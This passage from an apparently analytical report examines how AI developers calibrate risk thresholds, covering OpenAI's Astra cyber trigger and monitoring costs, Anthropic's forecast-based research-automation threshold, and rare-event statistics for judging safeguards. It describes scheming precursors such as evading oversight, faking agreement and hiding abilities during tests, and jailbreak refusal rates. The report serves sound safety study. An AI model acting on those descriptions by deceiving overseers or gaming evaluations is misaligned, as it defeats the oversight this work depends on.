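These results meet much of the first condition but do not match it exactly. The condition calls for "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system. It also calls for no human intervention, which the September announcement paraphrases as finding flaws "without a person guiding each step", a weaker requirement. OpenAI wrote that the evidence "all together" led it to its conclusion. That judgment seems reasonable, since few people would want to wait until more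 systems had been broken. But the confirmed firing, like the precautionary ones, depended on how strictly OpenAI's staff read the rule.

### What the Astra response cost

It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's slowdown was due to the trigger, because another event also contributed. In July, before the Astra finding, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening security in response when the trigger fired. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down.

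In the best-known part of the slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI later tied this pause, which included some of Astra's training, to the Hugging Face incident. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

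Two measures followed more directly from the Astra finding. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet the new standard, and on 18 August it reported that "a significant number" of these workloads were still paused. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it already required when it trained or evaluated its strongest models with tools. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.

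Monitoring the model took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running it, though OpenAI warned that the figure varied widely. The company wrote that the wider security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted and planned to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce them. Staff can calibrate these safeguards by reviewing blocked requests, since they can often tell whether a request was innocent, but they have no similar supply of cases for calibrating the Critical threshold.

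OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. It had done nearly all the demanding work in the preceding 25 days, before it had officially determined whether the model was Critical. 7 August is therefore the date that matters for calibration. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before acting, it would have run Astra under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

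### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic has since declared a threshold met mainly because of models it expects to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its stock-market filing to say it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

No single model caused this trigger to fire. The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy allows the threshold to be met in two ways. A model could be able to replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, which Mythos 5.2 seems far from doing. Or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress,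 with further acceleration likely.

The words "or expect" address the problem that tests on finished models can show that progress has doubled only after the faster research has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. Its August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which considered a crossing by mid-July plausible, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations nevertheless leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

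The determination came almost four months late if the threshold had been crossed in July, but early, as a warning should, if it was crossed only in Anthropic's forecasts. Outsiders can't tell which, because forecasts for future models are among the evidence that Anthropic had METR leave out. The filing also doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

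A trigger that has not fired can be just as hard to check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research.

The consequences of the November firing are also less definite than in Astra's case. Anthropic says it is "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes a plan, called "eyes on everything", to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including AI systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that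 no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was meeting a higher standard of safety.

### What these firings test

When a trigger fires, it tests whether a company follows its own procedure and shows how long the response takes. OpenAI described its preparations for the High level in biology in June 2025, about a month before it treated a model as High. With Astra, it announced restrictions within a day of its conclusion and took three weeks to get ready to restart the largest run. A developer could use such intervals to decide how far ahead of danger a trigger needs to fire. Three weeks is probably an underestimate for a company starting from nothing, because OpenAI had been hardening its systems since July.

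Under OpenAI's framework, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The people who judge whether a trigger has fired therefore work for the company that will pay for the response. This need not bias them against declaring that a trigger has fired, and the precautionary firings suggest that it often hasn't. But a record of firings made this way partly measures the company's willingness to declare them.

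Developers can learn how strong their safeguards are without waiting for an attack. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of them and GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to search for ways around its biological weapons filters and compared it with the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic counted this goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

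Such tests measure how often the barrier fails under a known kind of attack. Harm also depends on how many people try to get past it and what they could do with the answers they get. Astra's safeguards make both harder to observe, because OpenAI trained the model to refuse and gave only a small group access to its advanced cyber abilities.

### Moving thresholds without outcomes

Developers have nonetheless revised their thresholds several times. In April 2025, before any of the firings in the table, OpenAI reduced its framework to the High and Critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a category. It now handles persuasion through rules on how its models behave and limits on political campaigning. To stay in the framework, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put several other dangers, such as models that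 copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests, on a list for further research. It attributed the changes to its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field".

A clause in the same revision allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

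Anthropic's version 3.0, of February 2026, went further in the same direction by no longer promising to stop when a rival had a comparable model. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be no safer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of this argument. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, counts the change among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had been costly for the company, including aggressive filtering of biology questions and a delay to the Mythos model, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

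The broadest charge, in a picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, is that nine of the 12 leading companies, which it does not name, set thresholds "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The numbers match METR's count of safety policies, nine of which contained thresholds, but that count did not measure whether companies had weakened their policies. The documented case against OpenAI and Anthropic is narrower but stronger, because both made competitors' behavior a factor in their rules.

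Both companies say that competition makes promises by a single developer unwise, and both can point to delays that set them back competitively. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November 2026, says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's six-week delay is also substantial, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

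These delays count against the idea that companies simply give way whenever a rule is inconvenient, but they are less useful for calibration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold harmlessly to change the threshold or ignore the crossing, and expects it to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would like companies to honor thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. A company that decides case by case may well slow down at the right times, but nobody could use its record to check the written threshold, because the company didn't base its decisions on it.

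OpenAI promised a larger rewrite in August 2026. Most of the existing framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and OpenAI wants the new version to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. Some of this is already in use. In November, OpenAI described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. A separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, relates the company's practices to Californian and European law. When OpenAI published it, the company still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

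The most radical change is so far only a proposal. OpenAI suggests that all developers share a series of capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* successive pieces of a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

and lower is better. A model that is on average as unsure as someone choosing between eight equally likely continuations has a perplexity of 8. Testers can measure this cheaply and without clever prompting. The drawback is that perplexity is even further from harm than a test of hacking or biology, and a developer can make a model more dangerous by giving it better tools without changing its perplexity at all.

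To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that its model is monitorable, meaning that monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from its reasoning and actions. Testers can check this by giving a model opportunities to cheat and counting how often the monitors detect the cheating. Someone would still have to choose the number for this kind of threshold. But because the threshold determines when a developer must produce evidence about its safeguards, a bad choice would do less damage than it would for a threshold that has to mark where danger begins.

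## What statistics can conclude from no events or a few

A developer that has released twenty models without serious harm has learned something about the risk. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much, which assumes that every release has the same chance of harm and that the outcome of one does not affect the next. AI models fit neither assumption well, but even if both held, the developer would have learned less than it might hope.

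### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of harm in one trial. The chance of getting through *n* trials without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long harmless run would be a surprising piece of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they keep, called the 95 percent upper bound, solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

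Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. They advise using it only for more than 30 trials, because the approximation is rougher below that.

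For 20 releases without harm, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 15 percent on the chance of harm per release, and the exact bound is 13.9 percent. Twenty harmless releases are therefore compatible with a risk of almost one in seven per release. Getting the bound below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 harmless releases, or about 300 years for a developer that releases ten models a year.

If one of the 20 trials does end in harm, the equation needs an extra term for the chance of exactly one event:

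(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.05

The bound rises to about 21.6 percent. The change is modest for an event that might be a disaster, because the earlier bound already allowed for a fairly high risk.

An upper bound on a risk is higher than a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a single estimate when no events have occurred in *n* trials, which gives 2 percent for 20 trials. In one of their examples, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis and then sees no avoidable deaths in 50 patients, compared with a national rate of 1 percent. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 percent, so the hospital can't claim an improvement, but their estimate of 0.8 percent suggests that it can. They also warn that combining several upper bounds compounds the pessimism. For example, multiplying a bound on the chance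 of an attack by a bound on the chance that safeguards fail gives a figure more cautious than either bound was meant to be.

### How much harmless experience justifies inaction

Whether 13.9 percent is too high depends on what is at stake. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*. Applying it costs *C* whatever happens, while leaving it off costs *pL* on average. Applying it is therefore cheaper on average when

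*p* > *C*/*L*

Weather forecasters use this rule to advise people deciding whether to take precautions. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which precautions cost a tenth of the loss, so the user should take them whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10 percent.

If the loss is a thousand times the cost of the safeguard, the developer should use the safeguard whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.1 percent. A developer relying only on harmless trials would need about 3,000 of them to bring the 95 percent upper bound on that chance below 0.1 percent and justify leaving the safeguard off.

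To justify inaction, a developer would need about 3*L*/*C* harmless trials, where *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the safeguard, so the assumed loss matters more than the data. Twenty harmless trials justify inaction only if the loss is less than about seven times the cost, and forty only if it is less than about fourteen times. But two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand about the loss from a biological attack, if one has a local outbreak in mind and the other a pandemic. The developer needs 300 trials if the loss is 100 times the cost, and 300,000 if it is 100,000 times. No developer will have enough releases to make up for a disagreement of that size.

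The cost is uncertain too. Without knowing how much OpenAI spent on security work around Astra, for example, an outsider cannot calculate the ratio the company was acting on.

The rule also assumes that the safeguard prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the developer should act when the probability exceeds 2*C*/*L*, or 0.2 percent in the example. The rule minimizes average cost, which makes sense for a farmer who faces frost every winter. But a developer facing a catastrophe that can happen only once may reasonably want to act at a lower probability.

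### Two priors and one record

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about *p* before seeing the data. A convenient family is the beta distribution. Roughly speaking, a person with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior behaves as if they had already seen *a* harmful events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* more trials without harm, their estimate of the chance of harm in the next one is

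*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose two people look at the same record. One has a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The other is confident that the models are safe and has a Beta(1, 1999) prior.

| Prior | Estimate before any trials | After 20 harmless trials | After 3,000 harmless trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.033% |
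| Confident, Beta(1, 1999) | 0.05% | 0.0495% | 0.020% |

After 20 trials, their estimates still differ by a factor of about 90. With the action level at 0.1 percent, the person with the uniform prior applies the safeguard and the confident person does not, as each would have done with no data. Their estimates become close only after roughly 3,000 trials.

Statisticians have several priors meant to express ignorance, and these can give very different results when no events have occurred. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that after 20 trials without an event, the usual candidates put the 95 percent upper limit on the event's probability anywhere from nearly zero to 13.3 percent. These priors are also hard to believe. A uniform prior, for example, implies before any trials a 50 percent chance that harm occurs in more than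 half of them.

Some statisticians prefer to use prior knowledge. In one paper's main example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and a prior built around that figure lowers the limit to 0.11 percent. This works because the old agent had a long record and the new one does much the same job. When an AI model has just crossed a capability threshold, no older model above the threshold has a record of use without safeguards.

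Winkler and colleagues also warn that overstating a test's false-positive rate out of caution can make a positive result look less alarming than it should. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. Using the mean of their own distribution for that rate, they got 5.3 percent. A developer could make the same mistake by discounting a fired trigger because it had assumed a cautiously high false-alarm rate for its test.

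The mean probability of harm is the right figure for a decision about a single case, such as whether to apply a safeguard now. With a uniform prior, the mean falls below 0.1 percent after about 1,000 harmless trials, while the upper bound takes about 3,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, makes the related point that no prior is the most cautious for every question, and that a worst-case prior for one question can give optimistic answers to another.

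### The limits that software engineers reached first

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly airliners. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10 percent chance of one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an engineer could conclude from a long test without failures. For someone with no useful prior knowledge, they derived the chance of surviving a further time *t* after *t*₀ hours without failure as

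*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait would be over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

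Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the engineer must have believed before the test that the chance was already about 46 percent.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about a new one. If a company's methods have succeeded 20 times out of 20, and nothing else is known, the chance that they succeed next time is 21/22, which leaves the same 4.5 percent chance of failure as in the table above. Even this assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

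Redundancy was another hope, but separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. If three teams each write a version and the computer takes a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If their failures were independent, three versions that each fail once in a million runs would fail as a system about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

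The same caution applies to layers of AI safeguards. If a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and a separate filter catches 99 percent, one request in 10,000 would get past both if their failures were independent. If the same disguise fools both, as many as one in 100 could get through.

Littlewood and Strigini thought that designers should avoid needing such extreme reliability from software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from elsewhere.

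### Conservative Bayesian replies

Later researchers tried to avoid choosing a complete prior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as being 90 percent confident that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method reports the least reassuring answer that any of them gives after the test.

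This lets assessors state their assumptions honestly, but it usually requires a longer test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that, for small numbers of failures, it takes roughly ten times as many demands as an ordinary beta prior to support the same claim. Under some sets of beliefs, no amount of success after a single failure is enough, because part of the assessor's confidence came from the possibility that the software had no faults, which the failure rules out.

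Until a program fails, the possibility that it has no faults can support strong claims about its reliability. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) starts from an assessor's confidence that a program has no relevant faults. A program without faults will never fail, so 90 percent confidence limits the chance of ever seeing a failure to 10 percent.

A model that lacks a dangerous capability is in a similar position, since more users won't give it the capability. Testing for the capability supports a low estimate of the probability of harm better than counting harmless releases does, because tests can tell a developer what the model is able to do. But if the loss would be a thousand times the cost of the safeguard, 90 percent confidence is far too low, and the developer would need to be 99.9 percent sure that the capability was absent to go without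 the safeguard, unless it had other reasons to think harm unlikely.

### Successive models are not independent trials

The analysis so far has assumed that releases are independent draws from one process. But successive models from one developer are very similar, so a run of harmless releases is weaker evidence than the same number of independent releases would be.

Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers. One is *x*, the overall chance of failure, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure follows a failure. The probability of *n* successes in a row is

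(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals *x*, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ. When λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − *x*, so a thousand successes provide no more evidence than one. If λ is 0.8 for AI releases, meaning that a harmful model has an 80 percent chance of a harmful successor, the 95 percent bound after 20 harmless releases rises from 13.9 percent under independence to about 38 percent. The earlier formula for equally correlated observations gives an even higher bound. With a correlation of 0.8, twenty models provide little more evidence than one, and the bound after a single harmless trial is 95 percent.

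Nobody knows the right value of λ, and it can't be estimated from 20 releases without harm, because estimating how failures cluster requires some failures. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state how much he or she doubts independence, then take the worst case consistent with that doubt. In their example of a nuclear protection system, assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

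Rising capability is a more serious problem than correlation. Correlated trials can still test the same thing, but a developer builds each new model to do what the last one could not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a milder version of this problem, in which autonomous vehicles move to new driving conditions. In its example, an assessor starts with 80 percent confidence in the vehicle and 90 percent confidence in a link that lets evidence from the old conditions count in the new ones. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the vehicle is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 89.9 percent, where it levels off. This ceiling depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. Fewer hazards in the new conditions could justify the 90 percent confidence in the link, but a developer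 can't make that argument for a more capable model.

One practical option is to release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues in which a small early deployment limits the possible harm, and safe operation gradually builds confidence for a larger one. AI developers can similarly give a few users access first. But they often replace a model within months, and must rebuild some of that confidence each time.

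Safeguards further limit what we can conclude from the record, because they hide what would have happened without them. A harmless release under safeguards tests the model and its safeguards together, so it can bound the risk of that combination but not the risk of the model alone, which is what the threshold depends on.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

A developer could get many more trials by counting conversations instead of releases. If a million conversations are all harmless, the upper bound on the probability of harm is three in a million per conversation. Over a billion conversations, that bound still allows 3,000 harmful ones.

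*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn something from every test question, even if none of the sampled answers is harmful. A model's answers vary at random, so a question it refuses nearly every time may occasionally get a harmful answer. The method measures the chance of this, called the question's elicitation probability.

The greatest risk often comes from a few unusually effective questions. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests how the record should grow as the number of questions increases. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score,

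ψ = −log(−log *p*)

and assume that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose the most effective question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most effective in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in questions has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the best question in 10,000 will elicit a harmful answer 1 percent of the time (10⁻²), and the best in 100,000 will do so 10 percent of the time (10⁻¹). A tester who stopped at 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answers.

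Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 questions for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecast.

The average error was about a factor of 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, and 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. When the method used 900 questions to forecast 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the simpler one. Overestimating is the safer error, though the researchers point out that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time.

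They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each question gets a single try. This chance can be high even when every question is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 questions has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a computer can calculate that directly. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best question would produce the keyword more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice on such a question may differ from what it does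 when it can act freely.

The largest deployments in the study were only about a thousand times the size of the test, while real deployments can involve billions of questions. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which questions happened to be in the test. Above all, Jones and colleagues assumed that questions in deployment would resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when it fails and share what works.

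A developer could use such forecasts to calibrate safeguards. The researchers suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use and estimating how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The forecasts are harder to use for setting a capability threshold, because a harmful answer is only one step towards harm, and the method cannot estimate how many people who receive one could act on it.

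## Precursor capabilities and alert thresholds below the danger level

Developers rarely see the harm that a capability threshold is meant to prevent, but they can test for precursor capabilities without hurting anyone. If precursors appear in a known order and at a known pace, developers can also use them to estimate how much time is left to prepare.

### "But for" skills

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) defines precursors as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. Pistillo and Stix, researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, took the idea from event trees in nuclear safety. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. An engineer can follow any path to a serious accident and count the failures that still have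 to happen.

The paper's example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs to be a locksmith, and a locksmith needs to understand locks and be good with tools, which takes hand-eye coordination. The most basic requirements are being able to see or feel the vault and to hold the tools.

A precursor test is better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. If a skill is necessary for a model to be dangerous in a particular way, a trigger based on that skill would never miss a model that is dangerous in that way. It would produce many false alarms, though, because most models with the skill would lack the other capabilities needed to cause harm. A more basic skill gives a longer warning but more false alarms.

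Ruling out danger because a model lacks a precursor skill depends heavily on that skill being necessary. A developer who is 95 percent sure that a skill is necessary, and who finds that a model lacks it, can conclude only that the chance of danger is at most 5 percent, which is 50 times the 0.1 percent limit in the earlier example of a large loss.

Pistillo and Stix arrange precursors in zones along a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They contrast these zones with the thresholds in company frameworks, which are levels of capability and need not be causally connected to one another. The table summarizes their worked example, scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

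| Zone | Some of the abilities in it |
|---|---|
| 1 (farthest from the red line) | Reasoning that others can affect it, and that oversight might apply to it |
| 2 | Reasoning about exactly what oversight it is under, and about its goals differing from other people's |
| 3 | Reasoning that it is less likely to succeed if discovered, and that it needs to evade or weaken oversight |
| 4 | Achieving goals covertly, understating its abilities, faking agreement with its overseers in tests |
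| 5 | Achieving goals covertly and faking agreement under strong oversight |
| 6 (nearest) | Gaming evaluations without being noticed |

Some links are close to logical truths. For example, a system that cannot reason that other people can affect it cannot reason about the need to undermine their oversight. Other links are looser. Pistillo and Stix offer the example only as an illustration, and they would like to see a network with an arrow for each causal link, such as one from achieving goals to achieving them covertly.

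From zone 4 onwards in the example, the model can hide its abilities. A test that relies on the model doing its best may therefore stop working where the developer most needs it, so the alert for scheming belongs in zone 3 or earlier.

Pistillo and Stix developed the zones mainly so that developers could tell government AI safety institutes about precursors as soon as they found them. At the time, outsiders often learned of test results late. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but published its system card, which reports its safety tests, almost three months later. If a government is responsible for part of the response, such a delay shortens its warning time.

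### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) still uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. "Early warning evaluations" estimate how near a model is to one of these levels. Each level also has an alert threshold, which should fire if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold can reflect expert opinion as well as test scores.

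When an alert fires, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, analyzes the risk, and draws up a response plan. An alert therefore commits the company to much less than reaching the critical level does, so a false alarm wastes less effort.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which, like alert thresholds, lie below a critical level. An alert threshold is a warning that danger may be near, whereas a Tracked Capability Level marks a point where a model may already pose a risk that Google calls significant, though not severe. Google has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for AI research, and for misalignment, where the level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches one needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, that assessment must also draw on a safety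 case. If lesser harms turn out to be more frequent, Tracked Capability Levels might be the first thresholds with a record of outcomes.

Google can move an alert threshold in two situations. If faster progress makes the safety buffer (the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level) inadequate, the company may adjust the threshold or test more often. If an alert fires but the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may include updating the threshold.

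Developers can calibrate alert thresholds in close to the ordinary way. Safeguards hide whether a model would have caused harm, but a developer can still test the model with them switched off. After an alert, later tests can show how long a successor took to reach the critical level, if one did. The developer could compare that interval with the time it needed to prepare, and move the alert threshold accordingly. Google's alert for cyberattacks has already fired for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not reach the critical level, so Google has at least one interval to measure.

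This calibrates the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level. If the critical level is in the wrong place, even a perfectly timed alert will warn of the wrong thing. The timing also tempts a company to raise the alert threshold, since it considers the change just after the alert has fired, when the work it caused is most visible. Writing down beforehand how large the buffer should be, and why, would make it easier to tell whether a later change is a correction or an excuse to avoid that work.

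How often a developer tests matters as much as where it sets the alert threshold. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. To decide whether to repeat it, Google checks versions of the model after each round of post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

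Anthropic's policy used to contain a more mechanical rule, under which a new assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in drawing out what a model can do. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes about seven months to quadruple, so the six-month limit comes first. If it grows a hundredfold a year, it quadruples in less than four months, so testing speeds up without a change to the rule. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied instead on periodic Risk Reports, which can include evidence that no single formula covers but don't automatically become more frequent when progress accelerates.

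### How large the buffer has to be

The size of the buffer follows from four quantities. Suppose capability doubles every *D* months, tests come every *T* months, the response takes *R* months to put in place, and tests understate what a model can do by a factor *E*, the elicitation gap. Capability has to be measured on a scale where doubling makes sense, such as the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A percentage score won't work, because a score above 50 can't double.

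The worst case is a model that scores just below the alert threshold *A* on the day of a test. Its real capability is then almost *EA*, and nothing happens. By the next test, capability has grown for *T* months, and the alert fires. It grows for another *R* months before the safeguards are ready, by which time it has reached

*E* × *A* × 2^((*T* + *R*)/*D*)

For the safeguards to be in time, this must be no higher than the danger level *L*. The alert therefore has to satisfy

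*A* ≤ *L* / (*E* × 2^((*T* + *R*)/*D*))

Suppose the danger level is 40-hour tasks, tests are three months apart, a response takes three months, the elicitation gap is 1.5 and capability doubles every four months. The formula puts the alert at 9.4 hours. A model that tests just below the alert can actually do tasks of about 14 hours. By the next test, three months later, true capability has reached 24 hours and the alert fires. Three months after that, it reaches the danger level of 40 hours.

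The next table gives the highest safe alert as a percentage of the danger level, for that case and some variations on it.

| Situation | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, response in 3, gap of 1.5 | 37% | 24% |
| Same, but monthly tests | 45% | 33% |
| Same, but results reach the people responding 3 months late | 27% | 14% |
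| Same, but a gap of 3 | 18% | 12% |
| Same, but a response that takes 12 months | 15% | 5% |

If capability doubles every four months, a developer that needs a year to build its safeguards would have to set its alert threshold at a twentieth of the danger level. Almost any useful model might exceed that threshold. Preparing some of the safeguards in advance would then help more than further argument about the threshold, because it would shorten *R*.

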